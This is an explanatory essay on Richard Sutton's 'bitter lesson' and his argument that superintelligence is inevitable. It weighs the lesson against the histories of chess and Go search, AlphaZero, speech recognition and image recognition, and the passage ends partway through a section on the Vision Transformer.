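# The bitter lesson and whether general methods make human-level and superhuman AI inevitable

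## What the bitter lesson says, and the argument that superintelligence is inevitable

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence (AI) research, general methods that use growing amounts of computation have eventually beaten methods that rely on what people know about a subject. Richard Sutton named it in a short essay in March 2019. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, a way for machines to learn by trial and error, and shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for that work. In September 2025 he made a much larger claim, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level. Getting from the first claim to the second takes several further steps, and most of the disagreement is about those steps.

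### Some basic terms

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Adjustable numbers called weights determine which output a given input produces. The neural network in a phone keyboard, for example, takes the words typed so far and produces a score for each possible next word.

Training sets the weights. A computer gives the network part of an existing sentence, compares the network's guess at the next word with the actual word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over a huge number of sentences. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which increases with the size of the network and the number of sentences.

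A language model is the same kind of next-word predictor at a vastly larger scale. Developers train it on text from much of the internet, then usually train it further to make it useful.

Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards rather than correct answers. The system tries actions, and training adjusts its weights to make the rewarded ones more likely. A keyboard trained this way would offer a suggestion and count a tap on it as the reward.

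### The 2019 essay

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) starts from the fact that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Sutton writes that most researchers have nevertheless worked as if the available computation were constant, in which case adding human expertise would be one of the only ways to improve a program. But far more computation becomes available a little after a typical project ends. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), finds that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. That comes to a factor of 3.4 over a three-year project and nearly 58 over ten years.

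Suppose experts write rules that make a game-playing program as strong as a plain program with fifty times the compute. If the same money buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, the plain program reaches that strength in a little under ten years, with no new ideas from anyone. But the experts' program runs on the cheaper hardware too, so on this arithmetic alone it would keep its lead forever. Sutton therefore needs a further premise, which he asserts, that the human-knowledge approach tends to complicate methods in ways that leave them less able to benefit from extra computation. This premise is empirical, and the surprising part of the lesson depends on it.

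Sutton condenses the history into four observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it gives the researcher personal satisfaction.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

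Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He calls the lesson "bitter" because the winning approach was not the one researchers had favored. In chess, the researchers whose approach lost complained that brute force was not a general strategy.

Search means generating many possible moves, plans or solutions and evaluating them to pick the best. A faster machine can examine more of them. Learning means adjusting a system's weights to improve its performance using data or experience. A faster machine can train a bigger network or play more practice games against itself. Sutton writes that these two methods "seem to scale arbitrarily" with computation. The word "seem" matters because he gives no formula for how much improvement additional compute produces, and his examples only cover performance up to 2019.

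He concludes from this history that people should stop trying to write the contents of minds into machines. Those contents, such as our ways of thinking about space, objects or other agents, are endlessly complex because the world is. People should build in only what he calls meta-methods, which are procedures that can discover such things. A programmer who followed this advice would give a robot a learning procedure and enough experience to find out that objects still exist when something hides them, instead of programming that fact in.

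### What the lesson does not claim

Some people now use "the bitter lesson" to mean more than Sutton's essay claimed. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* distinguishes a "soft" reading, that approaches built on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches built on computation, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs. The soft reading is close to Sutton's text, but the hard one is easy to find in 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* credits the advances from GPT-2 to GPT-6, successive language models from OpenAI, mainly to scale, and explains anything AI still cannot do as a place the lesson has not reached yet. The writer admits to exaggerating slightly, but if the claim is taken literally, no failure could count as evidence against it.

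Sutton does not hold the hard view. In a 2026 podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said that researchers do need "fancy algorithms", provided the algorithms scale with computation. In a 2025 IBM interview, published in Japanese as *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, he called extra computing power useful but not the core ingredient of intelligence. He also counts language models as both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, since they use enormous amounts of computation but depend on human text.

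Sutton doesn't think that prior knowledge must do harm. He concedes near the start of the essay that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", and he repeated the point to Sequoia Capital. His complaint is that, in practice, time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, and researchers become attached to the one they have invested in. His second observation predicts that building knowledge into a system will improve it, so such an improvement counts against his argument only if the advantage persists or widens as compute grows.

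The lesson is also compatible with specialized systems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues, for example, that as computation grows, the builders of a protein-folding system need to know less about proteins, but the system still benefits from working only on proteins.

Finally, Sutton gives no timescale. Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as an outsider to the field, points out in his notes on the essay that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. The lesson is therefore little help to someone choosing a method for the next decade, when a hybrid of knowledge and computation may well be the best choice. Nielsen treats the lesson as a heuristic rather than a reliable argument. That seems about right for a generalization from four well-chosen cases, although a heuristic with this record deserves some weight.

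### The four-step argument of 2025

The 2019 essay contains no forecast of human-level AI, let alone of anything beyond it. The forecast came six years later, in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. Sutton called it inevitable that digital intelligences, or humans augmented by them, will succeed present-day humanity, and gave four steps:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view that dominates, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
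2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

The claim that superintelligence will exist rests on steps two and three. Step one matters to that claim only if someone wants to stop the research, because it gives a reason to doubt that anyone could. Step four is about what happens afterwards, so superintelligence could arrive even if that step were false. Sutton gave each step no more than a sentence or two, and Patel agreed with all four immediately rather than testing them.

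Sutton likes the definition of intelligence by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. On that definition, figuring out intelligence, which is step two, means finding the computational principles by which a system gets better at reaching its goals. It would not require cataloging the contents of a mind, which the 2019 essay warns against attempting.

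The bitter lesson lends some support to two of the four steps, though it is not one of them itself. If the principles of intelligence are general methods of discovery, then cheaper computation makes it easier to test candidates and to get results from the right ones. There is also no obvious reason why a system that does not take its content from people would be limited to what people have achieved. Sutton made a similar point to Patel about AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that improved on its predecessor by dropping human knowledge and learning from its own play. But the lesson only compares two kinds of method, and one kind can beat the other every time and still stop improving well short of general intelligence.

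Sutton also treats the lesson less as a law than many of his readers do. Patel asked whether it would still apply once millions of AIs working as researchers could hand-craft solutions as fast as compute grows. Sutton answered that it was an empirical observation about 70 years of history, and that it "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years". He was talking about a world that already has human-level AI, so he was not withdrawing the forecast. But if the lesson is an empirical observation, anyone who uses it to predict progress toward superintelligence is extrapolating a trend, and has to give reasons for thinking the trend will continue.

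### Human-level AI and superintelligence

How much step three asks for depends on where the two bars stand, and Sutton did not define either. Genewein and colleagues set the lower bar at the median person: human-level AI does about as well as that person on most cognitive tasks. Because current systems already exceed people in many respects, they expect the first system to clear this bar to be superhuman at many tasks on the day it does so. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) puts the bar somewhat higher, at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and many writers use it to mean human-level AI.)

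Definitions of superintelligence vary more. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any individual, however clever. The philosopher David Chalmers opens *The Singularity* with this definition. Genewein and colleagues instead require a superintelligence to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about, so a program that surpasses everyone only at Go or at predicting protein shapes does not qualify. To illustrate the scale, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The machine must reliably beat them, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

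A research field of tens of thousands of people can do far more than the median person, so evidence that machines will reach the median person's level is weaker evidence that they will reach the field's. Below, "human-level" means the level of the median person and "superintelligence" means the level of large groups of experts, unless a writer defines the terms differently.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

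People who call superintelligence inevitable may mean any of three things, and each requires more than the one before it.

| Meaning | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Possible in principle | No law of physics or mathematics keeps machines at or near human ability. |
| To be expected if research continues | The condition above holds. Search and learning keep turning compute into ability. Chips, money, data and better algorithms keep coming in sufficient amounts. Researchers find whatever current methods lack, perhaps including the ability to keep learning from experience. Progress does not stall near the human level. |
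| Bound to happen whatever anyone decides | All the conditions above hold, and nobody manages to stop the research for good. |

The second outcome depends on every condition in its row except AI systems that do AI research, which could bring it much closer. If there were five such conditions, each independent and 90 percent likely, the chance that all of them held would be only 59 percent. The real conditions are surely not independent, and each becomes more likely over a long enough time span, but we should still be less confident in the conclusion than in any one condition.

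Chalmers argues for something like the second meaning. He says machines far beyond human intelligence will come "absent defeaters", such as a disaster or a lack of motivation to build them. Sutton's steps two and three, taken alone, are also claims of this kind. Adding step one moves his conclusion to the third meaning, because the absence of any dominant authority is supposed to mean that nobody can arrange a different outcome.

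The third meaning is close to what scholars call technological determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines the strong form as the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates social change. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often suggested AI development was unavoidable, and that Senator Richard Blumenthal drew on the same belief to argue that a pause was unfeasible. That conclusion requires a separate argument about what governments and companies are able to do, in addition to facts about what is technically achievable.

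*On Inevitability* (2026), an essay that rejects the third meaning, objects that "inevitable" by itself covers the entire future, in which almost anything will happen eventually, and proposes attaching a number of years to it. The number matters because even an inevitable development might be delayed. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts, think that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its development, and they propose a delay until 2040. Sutton's estimates are cautious for someone who speaks of inevitability. In the 2025 interview with IBM, he gave human-level AI a one-in-four chance of arriving within five years and an even chance within fifteen, which leaves half of the probability after 2040.

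## How search turned computation into skill in chess and Go

Sutton's first two examples are board games, which make a good test because the winner is clear and programs and people can play each other. The Elo scale turns results into ratings. A player rated 200 points above another should win about 75 percent of the time.

### Looking ahead in chess

A chess program chooses a move by examining what could follow it. It lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers, and so on. These moves form a tree with the current position at the root. Each level of the tree is one move by one player, called a ply.

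Most lines are too long to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and scores the position it has reached in each line, using a formula called the evaluation function. A crude evaluation function counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and subtracts the opponent's total from the program's own.

The program then works backward, using a procedure called minimax. When it is the program's turn, a position is worth the highest value among the available moves. When it is the opponent's turn, the position is worth the lowest, because a competent opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. For example, if move A allows two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and +1, then move A is worth +1.

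Now suppose the first reply to move B leads to a position worth −4. B can't be worth more than −4, so the program can drop it without examining the other replies. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, never changes the move minimax chooses.

A typical chess position offers about 35 moves, so a search eight plies deep has 35⁸, or roughly 2.25 trillion, final positions. If the program always tries the best move first, pruning cuts that to 2 × 35⁴ − 1, or about 3 million. At 200 million positions a second, pruning would reduce the search time from about three hours to about 0.015 seconds. Perfect ordering would require knowing the best moves in advance, so real programs examine more positions than this minimum but fewer than the full search, and their programmers put a lot of work into guessing which moves to try first.

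### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, ran this kind of search on 480 custom chess chips and could examine about 200 million positions a second. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that one of the team's original goals, while designing a predecessor, was to see what would happen if a chess machine became a thousand times faster.

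Sutton credits the victory to "massive, deep search" and calls the approach simpler than its rivals. But Deep Blue contained a great deal of chess knowledge. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) lists a complex evaluation function among the reasons for the machine's success, along with the chips and the parallel hardware. That function recognized about 8,000 patterns, and the team set most of their values by hand. Grandmasters helped prepare the opening moves. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team made the chips faster and added well over a thousand patterns, so we can't tell from the win a year later which change mattered more.

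A weaker version of Sutton's reading holds. The researchers who lost the argument had hoped to use chess knowledge in place of massive search, while Deep Blue's team used it to score the positions that such a search reached. This is evidence that search was necessary, but not that the knowledge was useless.

### Why the same method failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board and try to surround territory. After each player has moved once, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has about 130,000 (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*).

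Go was hard for search both because it offered so many moves and because nobody knew how to score the positions. If a Go position offers 250 moves, perfectly ordered pruning reduces an eight-ply search to about 8 billion final positions, which a machine with Deep Blue's speed could examine in 40 seconds. But counting material is nearly useless for scoring them because all stones are alike, and whether a group of stones will survive may depend on moves far beyond the search. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist managed to find successful heuristics for Go. A computer victory over humans came in 2016, nineteen years after the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred.

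The first big advance, in 2006, was a way to do without an evaluation function. From the position in question, the program plays the game out to the end with more or less random moves and records who won. One such game is almost worthless as evidence, but the average of thousands is a usable estimate. Monte Carlo tree search combines this estimate with a tree that grows mainly where the play looks promising. It repeats four steps:

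1. Go down the tree from the current position, choosing the move with the highest selection score each time, until reaching a position not yet examined.
2. Add that position to the tree.
3. Estimate who is winning there.
4. Carry the estimate back up the line, updating the average result and the number of visits for every move along it.

The selection score has to balance moves that have done well against moves the program has barely tried. In the version that DeepMind later used for its program AlphaGo Zero, it is

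selection score = Q + k × P / (1 + N)

where Q is the average result after the move so far, N is the number of visits to it, P is the probability that a neural network gave the move before any search, and k is a factor shared by all moves in the position. Take k as 1. A move with an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.6 and 99 visits scores 0.506. A rival with an average of 0.45, a probability of 0.2 and a single visit scores 0.55, so the search tries the rival next. If two more visits leave the rival's average unchanged, its score drops to 0.50 and the search returns to the first move. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

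### Learning the evaluation from self-play

Programs had already learned to evaluate positions for themselves in backgammon. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned the game by playing against itself. It used temporal-difference learning, a method Sutton had published in 1988. After every move, training shifts the network's estimate of its winning chances toward its estimate for the next position, and at the end of the game toward the actual result. A version that received only the raw board matched the best earlier programs after about 300,000 games. Tesauro then added hand-designed features and a short search, and the later versions came close to the best human players.

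For a long time the method did much worse in chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reviews the attempts. NeuroChess, a 1995 program with 175 hand-designed inputs, won only 13 percent of its games against a conventional program. Twenty years later, Giraffe played at roughly the level of an international master, still well below the leading engines. A general method can therefore work in one domain decades before it works in a similar one.

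DeepMind's AlphaGo combined learning with Monte Carlo tree search. One network, trained first on expert human games, suggested moves, and another estimated who would win. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

Unlike AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero did not train on human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a loop that starts with a randomly initialized network. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the winner. Tree search uses both to run 1,600 simulations, and each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability. These new probabilities are usually much better than the network's own. The program uses them to choose its move, then repeats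 the process until the game ends.

Training then adjusts the network in two ways. It brings the network's move probabilities closer to the ones from the search, and the estimate of the winner closer to the actual winner. In symbols, it reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights, where z is the result (+1 or −1), v is the network's estimate of it, π is the search's probability for each move and p is the network's.

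Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 percent, but the move does well in the search and receives 960 of the 1,600 simulations, or 60 percent. Training then pushes the network's probability toward 60 percent. The next search starts from a better guess, so the same number of simulations achieves more, and its results become the next training target. The final score keeps this loop from merely reinforcing the network's existing estimates, because it is determined by the rules of Go.

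DeepMind soon generalized this into AlphaZero, which used the same algorithm and almost the same settings for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, though it trained a separate network for each game. Training used 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to adjust the network.

| Program | Training by self-play | Opponent | Result in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
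| AlphaGo Zero, first version | 4.9 million games, 3 days | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 100 wins |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million games, 40 days | AlphaGo Master, which also used human data | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games, 9 hours | Stockfish 8 | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games, 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
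| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games, 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, first version | 60 wins, 40 losses |

Some people criticized the chess match because Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed minute for every move. DeepMind published a longer match in 2018, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

Two of the AlphaGo Zero experiments bear directly on the bitter lesson. In the first, the researchers trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. As Sutton would expect, human knowledge helped at first but produced a weaker player in the end. The second experiment removed the search. The larger network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its first choice without lookahead, and 5,185 when it searched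 for five seconds a move. Most of the program's superiority over people therefore depended on further computation during the game.

### What people still built in

AlphaZero's programmers supplied no openings, piece values or strategy, but they did supply perfect knowledge of the rules. The search used the rules to work out the position after each move and to score finished games. The programmers also matched the network's inputs to the grid of the board and scaled the random variation in its play to the typical number of legal moves. This is very little compared with Deep Blue's 8,000 patterns, but the rules are valuable because they give the program an exact simulator of everything it has to deal with.

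One thing they removed is instructive. A Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero exploited this to get eight training positions from each one. AlphaZero did not, since chess lacks the symmetry, and still beat the first version of AlphaGo Zero. (DeepMind had trained its best Go programs for about a hundred times as long, so this was not a win over the strongest version.)

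People also contributed ideas about learning itself. In Silver and colleagues' tests on Go, a newer network architecture added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks of the original AlphaGo into one added roughly another 600. Neither idea contains any knowledge of Go. Both are general improvements of the kind Sutton favors, but cheaper chips alone would not have produced them.

### How the strongest chess engine changed

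The history of Stockfish, an open-source engine written by volunteers, is a longer test of the lesson than any single match. The version that AlphaZero beat scored a position by adding up hand-designed features such as pawn structure, mobility and the safety of the king, each with its own weight. It examined 70 million positions a second against AlphaZero's 80 thousand. (AlphaZero was not using a thousandth of the computation, because running a large neural network on one position takes vastly more arithmetic than adding up a list of features.)

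In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, using a design borrowed from shogi programs. It runs fast enough on ordinary processors because a move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can update the previous calculation instead of repeating it. Stockfish used the network alongside its hand-written evaluation until 2024, when the developers deleted the hand-written one in version 16.1. A contributor to *The future of computer chess*, a 2025 discussion on a forum for engine programmers, describes the same change across the field and credits new hardware with making it possible.

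The developers did not adopt AlphaZero's search, however. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta, with many rules about which moves to try first and which to examine less deeply, some of them specific to chess. In May 2026, this hybrid, in version 17.1, ranked first on the blitz list of CCRL (2026), a volunteer project that plays engines against one another, with a rating of 3,792. Blitz games on that list allow each player about two minutes plus one second a move. Sutton's pattern closely fits the evaluation function, since expert features helped for decades, then reached their limit and gave way to learning. It fits the search less well, because the rules programmers have developed over the years still make the engine stronger.

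### Hardware or software?

Sutton's argument also implies that faster machines account for much of the progress. Thompson and colleagues collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in strength. The figure for Go was almost the same, at 246 points. But newer programs had better software as well as faster machines, so this comparison attributes some of the gains from software to hardware.

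A cleaner test is to run different engines on equal hardware, as Tom Adamczewski did in a 2022 study. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, report that he found hardware roughly twice as important as software to progress in chess, but they later describe hardware's share as only slightly larger. AI Impacts, a research group, attributes around half of the progress in both chess and Go to hardware and warns that the estimates are very noisy.

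The opposite test gave a very different answer. In *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the pseudonymous writer hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, on a modern processor against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none. From this, hippke calculated that about 200 times the computing power had raised Rebel's rating by 274 points. The total gap between Rebel on its old machine and Stockfish on a new one was 1,215 points, so hardware explained 23 percent of the progress and software 77 percent. Between the Stockfish versions of 2013 and 2021, the split was closer to even.

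These results conflict less than they seem to. Rebel gained only about 120 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, half of what Thompson and colleagues found across all programs, because each further speed-up helps an old program less. A faster machine can easily substitute for better software in reaching the playing strength of the mid-1990s, but no affordable machine would bring Rebel to today's strength.

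Much of the gain from software also came from better search rather than built-in knowledge. One contributor to *Hardware vs Software*, a thread on the same programmers' forum, estimates that the number of moves a program effectively has to consider at each ply fell from 40 under plain minimax to 6 with alpha-beta, then to 4 in the early 1990s and later to 2. In a 20-ply search, going from 4 to 2 reduces the work by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. A reply points out that this exaggerates the benefit, because a program that skips more moves plays worse at any given depth. Even so, better search gets more skill out of computation, which is what Sutton asks of a method, so hardware's share of the gains can't settle on its own whether the lesson is right.

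### Where search stops working

The computation that search requires grows exponentially with depth, and better chips don't change that. *Learning to Play* puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. A machine with Deep Blue's speed would need around 10²¹ times the age of the universe to visit each of them once. Genewein and colleagues conclude that brute-force search fails in virtually every non-toy domain, including chess, no matter how much compute it gets. The gains come from searching more efficiently, using better initial guesses about where to look and quick estimates instead of complete lookahead.

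This corrects the popular version of the bitter lesson, in which more computation is enough. It is a weaker objection to Sutton's own version, because AlphaZero learned its guesses and estimates, and learning itself uses computation. People still have to find the procedures that make this learning possible, which can take many years, as the gap between TD-Gammon and AlphaZero shows.

Search also needs a way to predict what each action will lead to. In chess the rules provide this exactly. A robot in a kitchen or a company entering a market has no such rules, and prediction errors accumulate with every step of a plan. DeepMind's MuZero, announced in 2019, closed part of this gap by learning its own model of how games unfold. It matched AlphaZero without a copy of the rules to search with. But it could learn from millions of games, each of which took very little computing to play and ended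 with a definite result.

Finally, search needs a reliable test of success, and the harder a program searches, the more reliable the test has to be. Silver and colleagues argue that in chess, minimax tends to carry the largest errors of the evaluation function up to the root because it takes the best value at every level, whereas Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so errors partly cancel. Averaging can't remove an error that all the positions share. Formal mathematics avoids this problem because a proof checker accepts or rejects each finished proof. Business plans have no such checker, so a program that searched thousands of them for the highest predicted profit would tend to choose one whose profit was overestimated.

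## How learning replaced hand-built features in speech, vision and language

Sutton's other two examples, speech recognition and computer vision, depend mainly on learning. Recordings and photographs don't follow explicit rules as chess does, and nobody can write down exactly which patterns of sound make up the word "seven". Engineers built early systems as pipelines of hand-designed stages, each of which passed its result to the next. Learning replaced these stages one at a time, and some are still in use.

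### Hidden Markov models

In speech, the method that Sutton credits with the first breakthrough is the hidden Markov model. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, a review from 1994, explains a simple version, which *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* builds up in four steps:

1. Measure the recording 100 times a second, noting how much energy it has at each frequency. Replace each measurement with the closest of 256 standard patterns, so that the recording becomes a string of pattern numbers.
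2. Represent each speech sound by three states, which correspond roughly to its beginning, middle and end.
3. Give each state a probability of producing each of the 256 patterns, and a probability of staying in that state or moving to a later one.
4. To find how well a sound fits a stretch of the recording, multiply the probabilities along a path through its states.

Suppose three successive measurements come from three states: the beginning, middle and end of a sound. The states produce the observed patterns with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and the two moves between states have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. This path then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0012. If the best path through another sound's model scores 0.0003, the first sound fits four times as well. The states are called "hidden" because the recording contains only the patterns, and many paths could have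 produced them.

A training algorithm sets the probabilities. It starts with rough values, estimates which state produced each measurement, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats the last two steps about five times. It needs recordings, transcripts and a pronunciation dictionary, but nobody has to mark where each sound begins. This training replaced hand-written rules about what each speech sound looks like in a recording.

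### What won the 1970s competition

Sutton writes that in an early speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defense research agency, hidden Markov models used much more computation than methods based on human knowledge and beat them. The project's records contradict his account.

The project ran from 1971 to 1976. Its main targets, according to Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, were for a system to handle connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary, misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences, and use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reproduces the final results.

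| System | Average number of possible next words | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 33 or 46, depending on the grammar | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met the targets. Before it processed any recordings, a program spent 13 hours building a network of 15,000 points from a grammar, a set of pronunciations and rules for how sounds change where words meet. Each complete path through the network was one way of pronouncing a permitted sentence. Harpy worked through a recording from left to right, scoring many paths at once and dropping any that fell too far behind the best. This method, called beam search, typically compared the sound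 with only about 3 percent of the network.

Harpy descended from Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system that was a hidden Markov model, but was not one itself. Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), explains that Harpy kept Dragon's idea of a single network but left out the probabilities of moving between states, which are half of what defines a hidden Markov model. In tests on a range of tasks, Dragon got 51 percent of sentences wrong, against 69 percent for the knowledge-based Hearsay-I, and ran 5 to 10 times more slowly. That comparison fits Sutton's account. But Harpy, which won among the four finalists, relied on hand-written language rules and used the least computation of the four.

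The comparison was uneven because HWIM's grammar allowed far more possible next words and Hearsay-II's figures come from only 22 sentences. Petrick (1977), in *Report of the ACL 1977 Annual Meeting Panel on Speech Understanding*, summarizes how members of three teams explained Carnegie Mellon's success. They cited its more restrictive grammar, its faster testing (ten sentences an hour against HWIM's ten a night), and its emphasis on general AI techniques over linguistic principles. The last reason is closer to Sutton's point. Erman and colleagues add that Harpy's efficiency let it search more of the possibilities before discarding any.

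Sutton is not alone in remembering the contest differently. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group at the time, called Dragon clearly the best of the systems more than thirty years later. (IBM attended the project's meetings but did not compete.)

### From statistics to deep learning in speech

Statistical methods did win in speech recognition, about ten years later than Sutton says. DARPA started a second speech program in 1984, and hidden Markov models soon proved better than the alternatives. According to *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, the program's word error rate then fell by a factor of five in five years. Faster computers helped by letting researchers run a large experiment overnight.

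Knowledge of speech helped too. The sound of a vowel depends on the sounds around it, so researchers trained a separate model for each sound in each context, which cut word errors by about half. People still supplied the pronunciation dictionary and the mel scale, a frequency scale based on human hearing. The review argues that future advances would have to come from better ways of adding speech knowledge to mathematical models.

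The next large advance in speech recognition came in 2011, when Microsoft researchers kept the hidden Markov model but used a deep neural network (one with many layers) to judge how well each slice of sound fitted each of the model's states. After training on 309 hours of telephone conversations, the new system got 16.1 percent of words wrong on a standard test. The older kind of system got 23.6 percent wrong with the same amount of training data and 17.1 percent wrong with 2,000 hours. By 2016, Microsoft had reduced the error rate to about 6 percent, roughly the rate of the professional transcribers it tested.

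Later systems dropped the hidden Markov model as well. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, is a single network trained on 680,000 hours of recordings to turn sound into text without a pronunciation dictionary. Its input is still a chart of sound energy on the mel scale, which spaces frequencies according to how people hear pitch. This piece of hand-built knowledge about hearing is still used, even though Whisper has neither the hand-written rules of early systems nor the statistical models that replaced them.

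### Vision: from SIFT to AlexNet

Before 2012, a typical system for recognizing objects in photographs began with SIFT, a method David Lowe published in 1999. SIFT picks out distinctive points in an image, such as corners. It divides a patch of 16 × 16 samples around each point into 16 squares. For each square, it measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions. This produces 16 × 8 = 128 numbers, which stay nearly the same if someone rotates the photograph or dims the light. The system then sorted these descriptions into types and counted how often each appeared. Only the last stage, which turned the counts into a label such as "cat", learned from labeled examples.

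A convolutional network learns the earlier stages too. It slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath and adds up the results. One filter might respond to vertical edges wherever they occur. The next layer applies filters to these responses, and so on, until the final layer gives a score for each label. Training sets the weights in every layer together, by the same procedure as for any neural network.

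The ImageNet contest settled whether learned features could beat hand-designed ones at recognizing images. This annual contest provided about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and allowed each system five guesses per photograph. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, missed the right answer 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the next-best team, which used SIFT and other hand-designed features. AlexNet had trained for less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) quotes AlexNet's creators as expecting their results to improve if they simply waited for faster cards and bigger datasets.

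Sutton writes that vision researchers have now discarded edges and SIFT. They did discard hand-designed edge detectors, but many of the filters that AlexNet learned in its first layer also detect edges. Earlier researchers were right that edges matter. They could design edge detectors by hand but had no comparable way to design the later layers, which AlexNet learned through training.

Faster graphics cards also explain only part of the progress that followed. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to the results of many image classifiers to separate the contributions of compute, data and algorithms. They attribute 65 percent of the improvement between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, to better algorithms and 35 percent to more compute. Like the changes to AlphaGo's networks, ResNet's main innovation was a general idea that people had to find. It added shortcuts that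 let signals skip layers, which work for sound and text as well as for images.

### The Vision Transformer experiment

Convolution itself builds in assumptions about images, because it combines nearby pixels first and looks for the same patterns everywhere. In 2020, Google researchers tested a network without most of that structure, the Vision Transformer. It cuts a picture into squares, often 16 pixels wide, and treats them like words in a sentence. Any square can influence any other from the first layer on, and the network has to learn which squares are neighbors.

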